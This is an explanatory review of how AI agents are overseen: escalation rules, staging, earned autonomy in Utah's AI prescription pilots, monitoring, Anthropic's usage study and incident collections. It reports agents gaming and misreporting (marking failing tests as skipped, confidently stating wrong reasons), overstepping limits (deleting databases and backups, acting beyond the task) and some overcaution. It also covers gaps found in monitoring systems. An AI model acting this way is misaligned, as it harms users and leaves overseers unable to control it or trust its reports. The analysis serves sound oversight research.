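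A designer has to label the sending tool before knowing which emails will be wrong or when anyone will notice, so it is safest to base the label on the worst email the tool could send. Safin and Balta's label is reasonable if the tool can reach only staff and every recipient may see every document. It is too low if some documents must stay within one department. The office could also test the label by recording how many misdirected documents staff pass on, how long they take to do so, and whether anyone acts on the documents first.

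Similar disagreements arise with other tools. Sufi used AI assistance to review the draft reversibility labels of 148 tools. The new ratings matched the draft for 75 tools and were higher, meaning harder to undo, for 67. The review wasn't an independent test, but some differences came from assumptions about who would see a change and who could repair it, so a label is more useful if it includes those assumptions.

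### Where staging fails

Staging protects a payment only until the commit. A payment order can wait in a queue, but once the money has left, recovering it may depend on the bank or the recipient.

Disclosures can happen without any write, so a system that stages only writes will let through a web request that contains a patient's name. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks on agents under different approval policies. A policy that asked before writes would have paused 18 of 29 harmful actions. A policy that also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read any data would have paused all 29.

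Many physical actions can't be staged. A robot can simulate moving a container of chemicals, but any real move takes effect immediately. Negotiation has a similar limit. Trofimov and Novikov note that an agent can't learn how the other side will respond without sending an offer.

For systems that could support drafts but don't, Safin and Balta suggest adding a separate staging layer in which a person starts the commit, though this adds some delay. The layer works only if the agent has no other way to reach the system. The developer also has to find out how each tool behaves. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools available through MCP and found that MCP's standard labels can't fully express whether a tool supports staging or safe reversal.

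Where staging isn't available, a tool can save what it needs to undo an action before taking it. In CoAgent, a tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and contents, because nothing could reconstruct them afterwards. People who need the database still can't use it until someone restores it.

### Delay and unreviewed drafts

A draft has little value until someone commits it. If an agent produces 60 drafts a day and an official can review 50, the backlog after 20 working days is 200 drafts, and a new draft waits four working days. During that wait, more of the records that the drafts would update will change, so more commits will fail the version test.

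Pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for someone to merge them, show how people cope with such a load. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out to double its output of merged pull requests with AI. After ten months, the company had nearly reached its target and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Automated review covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate of reverted changes stayed flat, so the lighter review didn't cause an obvious rise in bad code, although reverts don't capture every fault.

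Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported longer waits and shallower reviews. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month it covered, but were less likely to get a review. A short review queue may therefore mean only that nobody is checking the changes closely.

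Other drafts stay open. Of 115 fixes by Claude Code in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), developers had merged 66 and closed 25 without merging, and 24 were still open. Developers may have reviewed some of those 24, but none had yet fixed anything in the main code.

A designer can limit the backlog by capping the number of open drafts, so that the agent stops proposing changes until someone clears a few. The designer can also have low-risk drafts commit automatically after a waiting period, which gives the agent more autonomy but still leaves people time to discard a mistake before it takes effect.

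## Escalation and feedback

Most of the drafts in a long review queue may need no review. Designers can shorten the queue by having the agent handle routine cases alone and ask a person only about the doubtful ones. Safin and Balta call this tactic escalation, in which the agent chooses to pause because it judges that it can't or shouldn't continue alone.

An agent escalates when it needs help, whereas a checkpoint stops it at a fixed step. If a user asks the email assistant to write to Dana and the address book contains two Danas, an assistant that escalates asks which one the user means. If there is only one Dana, it sends the message without asking. A checkpoint before sending would stop it in both cases. Safin and Balta recommend escalation when an agent is more reliable on some inputs than on others and nobody can specify in advance where it will need help.

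*A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that contact people, has three triggers:

- the agent's confidence in its next action falls below a set threshold
- the action is irreversible, such as deleting a database
- the agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its allowed steps

The trigger for irreversible actions is a checkpoint, because a developer flags those actions in advance instead of leaving the agent to judge them. In each request, the agent explains why it stopped, what has happened so far and what it needs from the person. Safin and Balta warn that vague or too frequent requests erode users' trust.

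Some rules specify how an agent must respond to a problem but rely on the agent to notice it. Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions in Utah, must refer a patient to a clinician if the AI detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A patient can also ask for a human review.

### When a question is worth its cost

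*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how to decide when software should interrupt its user. The paper's scheduling assistant, LookOut, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility from 0 to 1, and the best option has the highest expected utility. The utilities below are invented.

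| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fill in an appointment | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, doing nothing is worth 0.2*p* + 1.0(1 − *p*), and asking is worth 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 33%, and asking and acting are equal when *p* is 75%. LookOut should therefore do nothing below the first threshold, ask between the two, and act above the second. An unwanted appointment window does more harm if the user is concentrating on other work. Lowering its utility from 0.1 to 0 raises the threshold for acting to 78%. LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves.

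An agent that already has instructions mostly has to choose between acting and asking. Let *p* now be the probability that its planned action is wrong, *L* the loss if so, *r* the chance that the person corrects the error, and *c* the cost of asking. Acting has an expected cost of *pL*. Asking costs *c*, plus *p*(1 − *r*)*L* for the errors that the person misses. Asking is therefore better when

p × r × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (r × L)

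Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice. A wrong payment would cost €500, and a question takes up €5 of someone's time.

| Chance that the person corrects an error | Ask if the probability of error is above | Expected loss prevented at a 5% probability of error | Worth €5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | €25.00 | Yes |
| 50% | 2% | €12.50 | Yes |
| 13.6% | 7.4% | €3.40 | No |
| 5% | 20% | €1.25 | No |

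Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, and 5% after 50 or more prompts. A person would probably do better with a specific question, such as whether an invoice is for €1,200 or €12,000. If answering questions tires people, the errors they will miss later should also count against asking.

A weak reviewer raises the threshold for asking, so the agent should ask less often, but that doesn't make it safe to act. With a 5% probability of error and a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, acting costs €25 on average and asking costs €26.60. If making the payment now is worth less than €25 to the user, the agent should neither pay nor ask. A designer could also stage the payment, or give the reviewer more information so that asking becomes worthwhile.

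*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a person who is always right. The agent should escalate when its probability of being correct is below 1 − *c*/*L*, a threshold of 99% for the invoice. In the paper's experiments the person is always right because the correct answer is defined as whatever people actually decided.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) covers a different case, in which a junior agent can hand its task to a senior one. The senior agent takes over completely, so it might fail where the junior would have succeeded. If *b* is the junior's probability of success and *q* the senior's, the junior should escalate when

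b < q − c/L + (cost of the junior's remaining steps)/L

Suppose a task has the same €500 loss and a €5 handover, and the junior has no steps left and a 90% chance of being right. The junior should escalate if the senior succeeds 95% of the time, which puts the threshold at 94%, but finish alone if the senior succeeds only 85% of the time, which lowers the threshold to 84%. The threshold is higher earlier in a task, because handing over also saves the cost of the remaining steps. The rule compares escalating now with finishing alone, and leaves out the option of working a little longer and then escalating.

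*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it or submit a question to a person who isn't always available. The best policy in this model is to ask after a certain number of searches have failed. In one example, the agent asks immediately if submitting a question costs 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. The agent may keep searching while it waits for an answer, as long as the expected saving exceeds the cost of another search.

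### Estimating the chance of error

All these rules need an estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong. The simplest estimate is the model's own confidence. A developer can ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct, or use the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, and have the agent escalate when its confidence falls below a threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how well eight models decide when to escalate. The main tasks were yes-or-no predictions about loans, hotel cancellations, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person. Some prompts included the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. By comparing each model's choices with and without this information, the researchers inferred the accuracy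 it implicitly assigned to its own predictions.

These implied ratings averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was close to its actual accuracy on average (80% versus 78%), but its estimates were too low by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and too high by as much as 27 on toxic comments. An overconfident agent asks too rarely. If the right threshold is 75% and its estimates are 15 points too high, it will act alone whenever its true accuracy is above 60%.

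Models also differed in how they used the same information. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was 53%, but GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Neither size nor model family predicted this threshold. All eight models are well behind the best current ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Still, a developer who changes models should measure the threshold again.

Another method is to run the model several times on the same request and escalate if the answers disagree. If a mail sorter chooses billing in six runs and legal in four, it should probably ask. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and software has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method also misses errors the model makes every time. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a coding agent proposed deleting a coworker's files because nobody had stated the rule against it,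 and it might well have proposed the same thing in all ten runs.

Conformal prediction uses past cases to turn a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. Suppose an office knows the correct department for each of 99 past letters and wants the set for a new letter to include the correct department at least 90% of the time.

1. For each letter, the system computes an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct department.
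2. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.8. The general rule is to take the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of past cases and *α* the permitted share of misses.
3. For a new letter, it keeps every department with a score of 0.8 or less, meaning a probability of at least 20%.
4. If only one department remains, the agent sends the letter there. Otherwise it asks.

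A letter with probabilities of 70% for billing, 25% for legal and 5% for personnel would therefore go to a person.

The 90% guarantee holds only if new letters resemble the old ones, so it can fail when a new type of benefit claim appears or an attacker writes misleading letters. The guarantee is also an average over all letters, including those the agent asks about. If half the letters come from one department and all the misses are among them, the agent could send up to 20% of that department's letters to the wrong place without asking.

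Developers can also train a model to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples that used the stated accuracy to calculate the expected loss from acting. The model then chose correctly in almost every case, including on a type of task left out of the training. When they removed the stated accuracy, the model made up figures and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to use a stated accuracy but not to estimate its own chance of error.

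Instructions helped less. Before the training, telling the model that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. When the model could also reason before choosing, the share was 79%. For GPT-5-mini, the instruction and reasoning together raised the share from 65% to 87%.

### Testing whether agents ask the right questions

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with missing information and a tool for asking a simulated person questions. A language model compares each question with a list of the task's obstacles. If the question targets an obstacle on the list, the agent gets the information it needs. Otherwise it gets the reply "irrelevant question".

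The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall, the share of obstacles the agent asked about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five obstacles. An agent that asks 50 questions and covers all five has 10% precision, 100% recall and a score of 18%. An agent that asks only two questions, both relevant, has 100% precision, 40% recall and a score of 57%.

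The score discourages agents from asking about everything, but it gives precision and recall equal weight. If a missed obstacle costs €500 and a needless question costs €5, the agent that asked 50 questions is much better, because its 45 needless questions cost €225 and the other agent's three missed obstacles cost €1,500. The simulated person also never gets tired, so the benchmark doesn't measure how asking too many questions would affect the quality of the answers.

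An AI from the company Doctronic, deployed in Utah, renews existing prescriptions or refers the patient to a doctor. According to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, clinicians considered 69% of its referrals appropriate. The other referrals resulted from a deliberately cautious design. The 69% figure measures precision, and it may be acceptable when a needless referral takes a few minutes and a wrong renewal could injure someone. To estimate recall, reviewers would also have to count the patients the AI should have referred but didn't.

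### What users report about delegation

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues examined what goes wrong when people delegate tasks to agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and developed a list of 23 types of failure. Using a language model to find and label the failures, they identified 6,623 in 4,367 posts. Four of the types concern how much an agent does without permission or how often it asks.

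| Failure | What the agent does | Reports | Share of all 6,623 reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | Acts outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Under-escalation | Takes a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Over-escalation | Asks when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Unsanctioned delegation | Creates unneeded sub-agents or gives them too much power | 42 | 0.6% |

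These are percentages of reported failures, not of tasks or users, so they don't mean that agents fail to ask in 4.2% of tasks. They also don't show that under-escalation is more than three times as common as over-escalation, because people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question. The language model probably missed some failures too. Against human labels, its average recall was 66%, though its precision was 95%.

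Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who each rated five types of failure. There was almost no correlation between how often a type appeared on Reddit and how many of these users had experienced it. Users rated the severity of over-escalation at 1.93 out of 5, among the lowest scores, while under-escalation was among the types they considered both severe and hard to notice. This supports giving more weight to questions an agent should have asked but didn't than to needless ones, although only 14 to 17 people rated each type.

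The most frequently reported failure, at 15.4%, was an agent that kept running without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. A limit on steps, like the one in *A2H*, would catch this without any estimate of confidence.

### Corrections, test results and track records

Escalation brings in a person for one decision, while feedback can change what the agent does afterwards and sometimes how often it needs a person.

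A correction during a task usually improves only the agent's performance. If the user tells the email assistant to use Dana's work address, the assistant sends a better email under the same permissions. A correction such as "ask me before you write to clients" lowers autonomy because it adds a pause. Stored corrections can also raise autonomy gradually. LookOut recorded which emails led its users to open the calendar, and could retrain on them. As its estimates improve, more emails should fall clearly above or below its thresholds, so it asks less without anyone changing a threshold.

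Results from the environment include failed tests, error messages and rejected payments. When a coding agent runs a test, sees it fail and repairs the code, its performance improves but its permissions stay the same. It may still involve its user less, because it can learn from the test what it would otherwise have had to ask. A harness can also lower the agent's autonomy after failures, for example by requiring it to ask the user after three failed repairs. Feedback from tests is useful only if the tests measure what the user wants. One user in Mittal and colleagues' data asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped.

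An agent's autonomy changes when someone uses its track record to decide what the agent may do without approval. This is often called earned autonomy. The agent may perform exactly as before, but a person checks fewer of its actions.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a report for Becker's Hospital Review, describes three stages of physician oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

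Other accounts differ on the details. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. In the last stage, physicians check 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. To advance, the AI needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

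The AI's agency stays the same throughout the pilot. It can choose only from preapproved treatments, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the pilot excludes oral medication and severe acne. The AI's autonomy rises between the first two stages, because prescriptions no longer wait for a physician's approval. On Safin and Balta's scale, it moves from level 4 to level 5. Under Feng's definition, the patient is the user, so removing the physician's approval doesn't change the level.

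### What justifies loosening a limit

The company's target of 95% agreement is a fairly weak test with only 100 patients. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot. If physicians judge one prescription per patient, an AI with a true agreement rate of 96% has about a 79% chance of reaching the target, and one with a true rate of 92% has about an 18% chance.

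The absence of serious harm is even weaker evidence. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no case among 100 patients, and a 61% chance among 500. In the first stage, physicians also stop bad prescriptions before they reach anyone, so any absence of harm is partly due to their work.

Agreement can also be misleading, because a physician who sees the AI's proposal first may approve it out of habit, as users of coding agents often do. Evaluators would learn more by having physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, or by planting a few wrong prescriptions and counting how many the physicians catch.

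Whether an AI meets an agreement target also depends on whose agreement counts. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, and agreement rose to 97% after a second physician reviewed the decisions. Only the second figure would meet a 95% target. The State of Utah's undated presentation *Healthcare AI* adds that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two physicians agree only 91% of the time, even a very good AI will struggle to reach 95% agreement with one of them.

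The asking rule gives a better standard than a fixed percentage. Approval can stop once it costs more than the loss it prevents, and a cautious designer would calculate that loss from the highest plausible error rate instead of the measured one. Suppose physicians disagree with 5 of 100 prescriptions and every disagreement is an error by the AI. The true error rate could be as high as 11%. If a wrong acne cream costs a patient €20 on average and a review costs €10, even a perfect reviewer prevents about €2 of harm per prescription, so approval can stop. If a wrong psychiatric prescription costs €5,000, the €10 review is worthwhile unless the error rate is below 0.2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 1,500 cases without an error.

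Legion's requirements are therefore stricter than Nolla's. A physician reviews each of its first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and the AI must agree with the physicians on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the AI must agree with them on more than 99%.

A record should also cover the cases in which the agent will act alone. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that physicians must check Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each class of drug. This is sensible because success with blood pressure tablets is little evidence of success with antidepressants. Ordinary patients' use of the system also shows little about how it handles deliberate misuse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that an outside security test found possible weaknesses under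 adversarial use, even though nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months.

Some critics wanted the state to restrict Doctronic much sooner. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026. A licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal then. Such a record can therefore accumulate at fairly low risk, if the practitioners review requests carefully.

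### What should tighten it again

A designer should restore approval after a serious injury, but also in response to earlier signs, such as falling agreement or an unexpected rise in side effects. A new group of patients is also a reason to restore approval. So is a change to the model or its instructions, because the old record describes a different system.

The number of escalations is harder to interpret. A fall may mean that the AI has improved or that it has become overconfident. Reviewing every escalated case won't show which, because the cases the AI failed to escalate appear only in the random sample.

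Small samples can miss a new fault for a long time. Suppose an update makes 2% of prescriptions wrong and physicians check 10% of them. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, a month's sample has about a 12% chance of containing no wrong ones. With 200, the chance is about 65%. When there are few patients, a fixed number of checks would work better than a fixed percentage. Physicians could also check every case for a while after each update.

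Oversight can be tightened without returning to full approval. The state removed one drug from the list that Doctronic's AI may renew and added outside validation of its data. Removing the drug lowers the AI's agency and leaves the rest of its work unaffected. Mittal and colleagues found that agent users also tended to propose permission changes for failures that involved autonomy. People who had experienced a failure of any type were more likely than those who had only imagined it to rely on better instructions or more checking.

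Agreeing on the response in advance also helps. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which governs the acne pilot, requires every party, including the company, to sign any amendment to the safety protocol. This protects against careless loosening but slows the response to a sudden rise in errors. A protocol could instead restore the approval requirement automatically when agreement in the sample falls below a set level, and require signatures only to remove it again.

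## Monitoring and interruption

Whether monitoring changes an agent's autonomy depends on what the person monitoring it can do in response. Late in Utah's acne pilot, for example, physicians check a sample of the AI's prescriptions after patients have received them, so the checks can only influence what the AI is allowed to do afterwards.

### What the watcher can do

Monitoring is not among the six tactics that Safin and Balta describe. They class delegation as a change to the workflow, tool restrictions as changes to tools, and staging as a change to the action. A log changes none of these, so having someone read it does not by itself change how the agent acts.

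Suppose an agent pays 40 invoices, one every 30 seconds, and misreads every amount from the 11th invoice on. Unless someone stops it, 30 payments will be wrong.

| Monitoring | When the person notices | Wrong payments | What the person can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log, read later | The next morning | 30 | The agent's permissions for its next run |
| A live display without controls | After 1 minute | 30 | The same |
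| An alert without controls | After 5 minutes | 30 | The same |
| An alert with a stop button | After 5 minutes | 10 | The rest of this run |
| A live display with a stop button | After 1 minute | 2 | The rest of this run |

Monitoring limits a run in progress only if someone can intervene. A log is still useful for later runs, because someone who reads it can remove the agent's payment tool or add an approval step. The new restriction, rather than the log itself, then lowers the agent's agency or autonomy. Someone watching a display without controls might still be able to intervene, though slowly, by phoning the bank and having it block the account.

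Interventions differ in how much they rely on the model. A user can redirect an agent by sending it a new instruction while it works, but this depends on the model following the instruction. The harness can pause or stop a run without the model's cooperation. After a pause the agent can continue from the same point, while a stop ends the run.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how an agent is designed, so a stop button lowers it a little even if nobody ever presses it. The button gives less protection when harm happens quickly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the coding agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Hardly anyone could read, understand and stop the command in that time, so only a gate or a restriction set up beforehand would have helped.

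Monitoring can also have gaps. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that outside testers had found several gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents.

### Anthropic's usage study

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy shows how people supervise agents in real use. It uses data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. The public interface covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link its requests into sessions, so the study analysed 998,481 individual tool calls instead. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the underlying conversations rather than reading them themselves.

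In Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but instead of approving each action, they let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

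The figures fit that account, but they also fit several others:

- **A different moment for the same correction.** Claude Code's default settings then required approval for each action. A new user could correct the agent by refusing a request, while a user with auto-approval had to interrupt. Experienced users may therefore correct the agent no more often than beginners do.
- **Harder tasks.** Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt more difficult work, which needs more human input.
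- **Longer turns.** If a beginner's turn lasts 45 seconds and an experienced user's lasts 81, then 5% and 9% are the same rate per minute. These lengths are invented, but a rate per turn can't rule this out.
- **Different people.** The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study, someone had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

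Claude sorted 500,000 user interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason for stopping, and the most common reasons were as follows.

| Why users interrupted | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
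| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

None of the common reasons for interrupting is specifically about a dangerous action, although some corrections may have prevented one. The interruption rate is therefore better evidence of steering than of safety oversight. It also doesn't show how many people were watching during the other 91% of turns.

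Among Anthropic's own employees, interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall is compatible with the rise among outside users because the employee figures track change over time rather than users' level of experience, and count interventions per session rather than per turn. It shows that a high rate of intervention isn't a goal in itself, since people may intervene less because the agent needs less correction.

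On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The agent can stop to ask even if nobody is watching, but only when it recognises that it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the count.

### What the million tool calls show

In the sample from the public interface, 80% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8%, looked irreversible, but the percentages don't show how many of these had no safeguard.

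People were involved less often in more complex tasks. By Claude's classification, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The estimates of human involvement are probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that when Claude said nobody was involved, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there. For example, a transcript can contain a user's message only because the agent is moderating it. Claude may also have missed some oversight, because a customer's staff could review the work later, outside Anthropic's view.

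The sample also counts each call separately, so a coding agent that edits files 200 times counts 200 times, while an agent that makes one large payment counts once. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results fairly easily. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades in the data took place.

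All the data come from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Auto mode is now the default, so beginners no longer start by approving each action, and the shift that Anthropic observed may look quite different today.

Anthropic uses the study to argue against rules that require a person to approve every action. It would prefer that regulators ask whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. The study's evidence on approval supports the argument against mandatory approval. To assess monitoring and intervention, a regulator would need to know whether people notice serious problems in time, which the study didn't measure.

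### Developers who rarely watch

Interviews suggest that many experienced users don't watch agents closely. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in July and August 2025 who all used agents for professional work at least weekly. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the results. They rarely monitored the agent as it worked, and most never deliberately read its reasoning.

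One likely explanation is that they split their work into small tasks. An agent that finishes in a few minutes gives its user little to watch, and the user can check the result soon afterwards. Checking only at the end works less well for a task that runs for hours or can do damage before it finishes.

Some participants relied on cues such as an unusually long run instead of watching continuously. This fits Anthropic's finding that 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which users can notice from how long a run takes. This cue doesn't alert them to mistakes made in a short run, such as deleting the wrong folder.

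The agent's own account of its work is also unreliable. One developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded confident even then. A display of the commands that actually ran would be more useful for deciding whether to intervene.

When developers found a problem partway through, redirecting the agent often failed. One participant said that giving it the right context didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. For these users, being able to stop the agent reliably was more useful than being able to send it corrections.

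Developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the work afterwards. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate description of what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. Others were much stricter. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. After each correction, developers might have to review everything again, because the agent could have changed other parts of the code.

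Twelve of the participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and most had generous budgets for using agents. The study can't show how common any habit is, but it shows that people who understand agents well may still choose not to watch them, often for sensible reasons.

### Losing the readiness to step in

Someone who rarely has to intervene may become worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because a more reliable system gives its operator less practice for the rare failures a person must handle. According to research by the engineer Mica Endsley, a supervisor also needs "situation awareness", an understanding of what is happening now and what it means. People who only monitor a system tend to lose that awareness, so they have to work out what is going on before they can take over.

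Wang and colleagues' collection includes a fatal crash involving a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months. On the last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 of 41 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The car issued seven visual and six audible warnings. The driver could have taken over at any moment, but neither that ability nor the warnings prevented the crash.

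*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that AI agents create the same problem. Users have to pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's plan, tools and results, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read. Over time, users' attention and skill decline. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training may reward confident summaries that discourage careful checking.

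The evidence in this position paper varies in strength. The research on older automation is extensive. The evidence on language models includes developers' own accounts and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a model to write essays, which differs from supervising an agent. The paper also cites the interviews with 17 developers, but Passi co-wrote both papers, so they aren't fully independent. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers comes closer to a direct test. The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is evidence that attention declines over hours, but not that skills fade over months. To test for fading skills, researchers would have to follow the same supervisors over a long period and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand.

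Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. This difference makes mistakes more serious, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Developers who split work into small tasks have already adapted to some extent.

Several of the proposed remedies for inattentive supervision would also help measure it. An organisation can plant known errors and give a supervisor who misses them a break or more training. It can also check whether review times stay the same as the work gets more complex, which would suggest that people have stopped reading closely. Supervisors can work in shifts, and regularly do the underlying task without AI to keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking supervisors is a form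 of workplace surveillance. If managers also use the results to judge performance, staff may learn to look attentive without reviewing the work carefully.

### Failures in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues' taxonomy, from November 2026, covers what happens when supervision fails. They searched two public databases of AI incidents for cases involving agents, checked 950 candidates against the original reports and kept 695. The incidents date from 2016 to 2026 and involve chatbots and voice assistants as well as newer agents. They sorted the failures into 12 types, and an incident could belong to more than one.

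They also recorded how autonomous each system was when it failed. A person took part at each step in 453 low-autonomy incidents, while the agent took the lead between points of human involvement in the other 242. The table shows the six types most relevant to monitoring and stopping, with percentages calculated from their counts.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | High-autonomy example |
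|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't see what the agent is doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) | An agent tidying a desktop removed 15 years of family photos |
| The user can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) | Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze |
| Nobody notices the error before it spreads | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) | A reversed login check went out in more than 170 apps |
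| The failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) | The PocketOS deletion |
| Someone tries to stop it or take over, and fails | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) | A telecom company's bot kept sending out technicians |
| Nobody can repair the damage | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) | An agent took a stranger off a gym waiting list and couldn't restore the place |

The biggest contrast is in the fourth row, where 54 of 60 cases involved high autonomy. This follows partly from the definitions, because a system counts as highly autonomous if it does a lot between points of human involvement, which also leaves people no time to intervene. The contrast still shows why a stop button is a weak substitute for a gate when an agent works fast.

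The percentages are shares of reported incidents, not rates of agent failure. Journalists are more likely to cover a deleted database than a run that someone stopped in time, so successful interruptions are nearly absent from the collection. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so some differences may reflect newer products. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, although none of the 23 required a new type.

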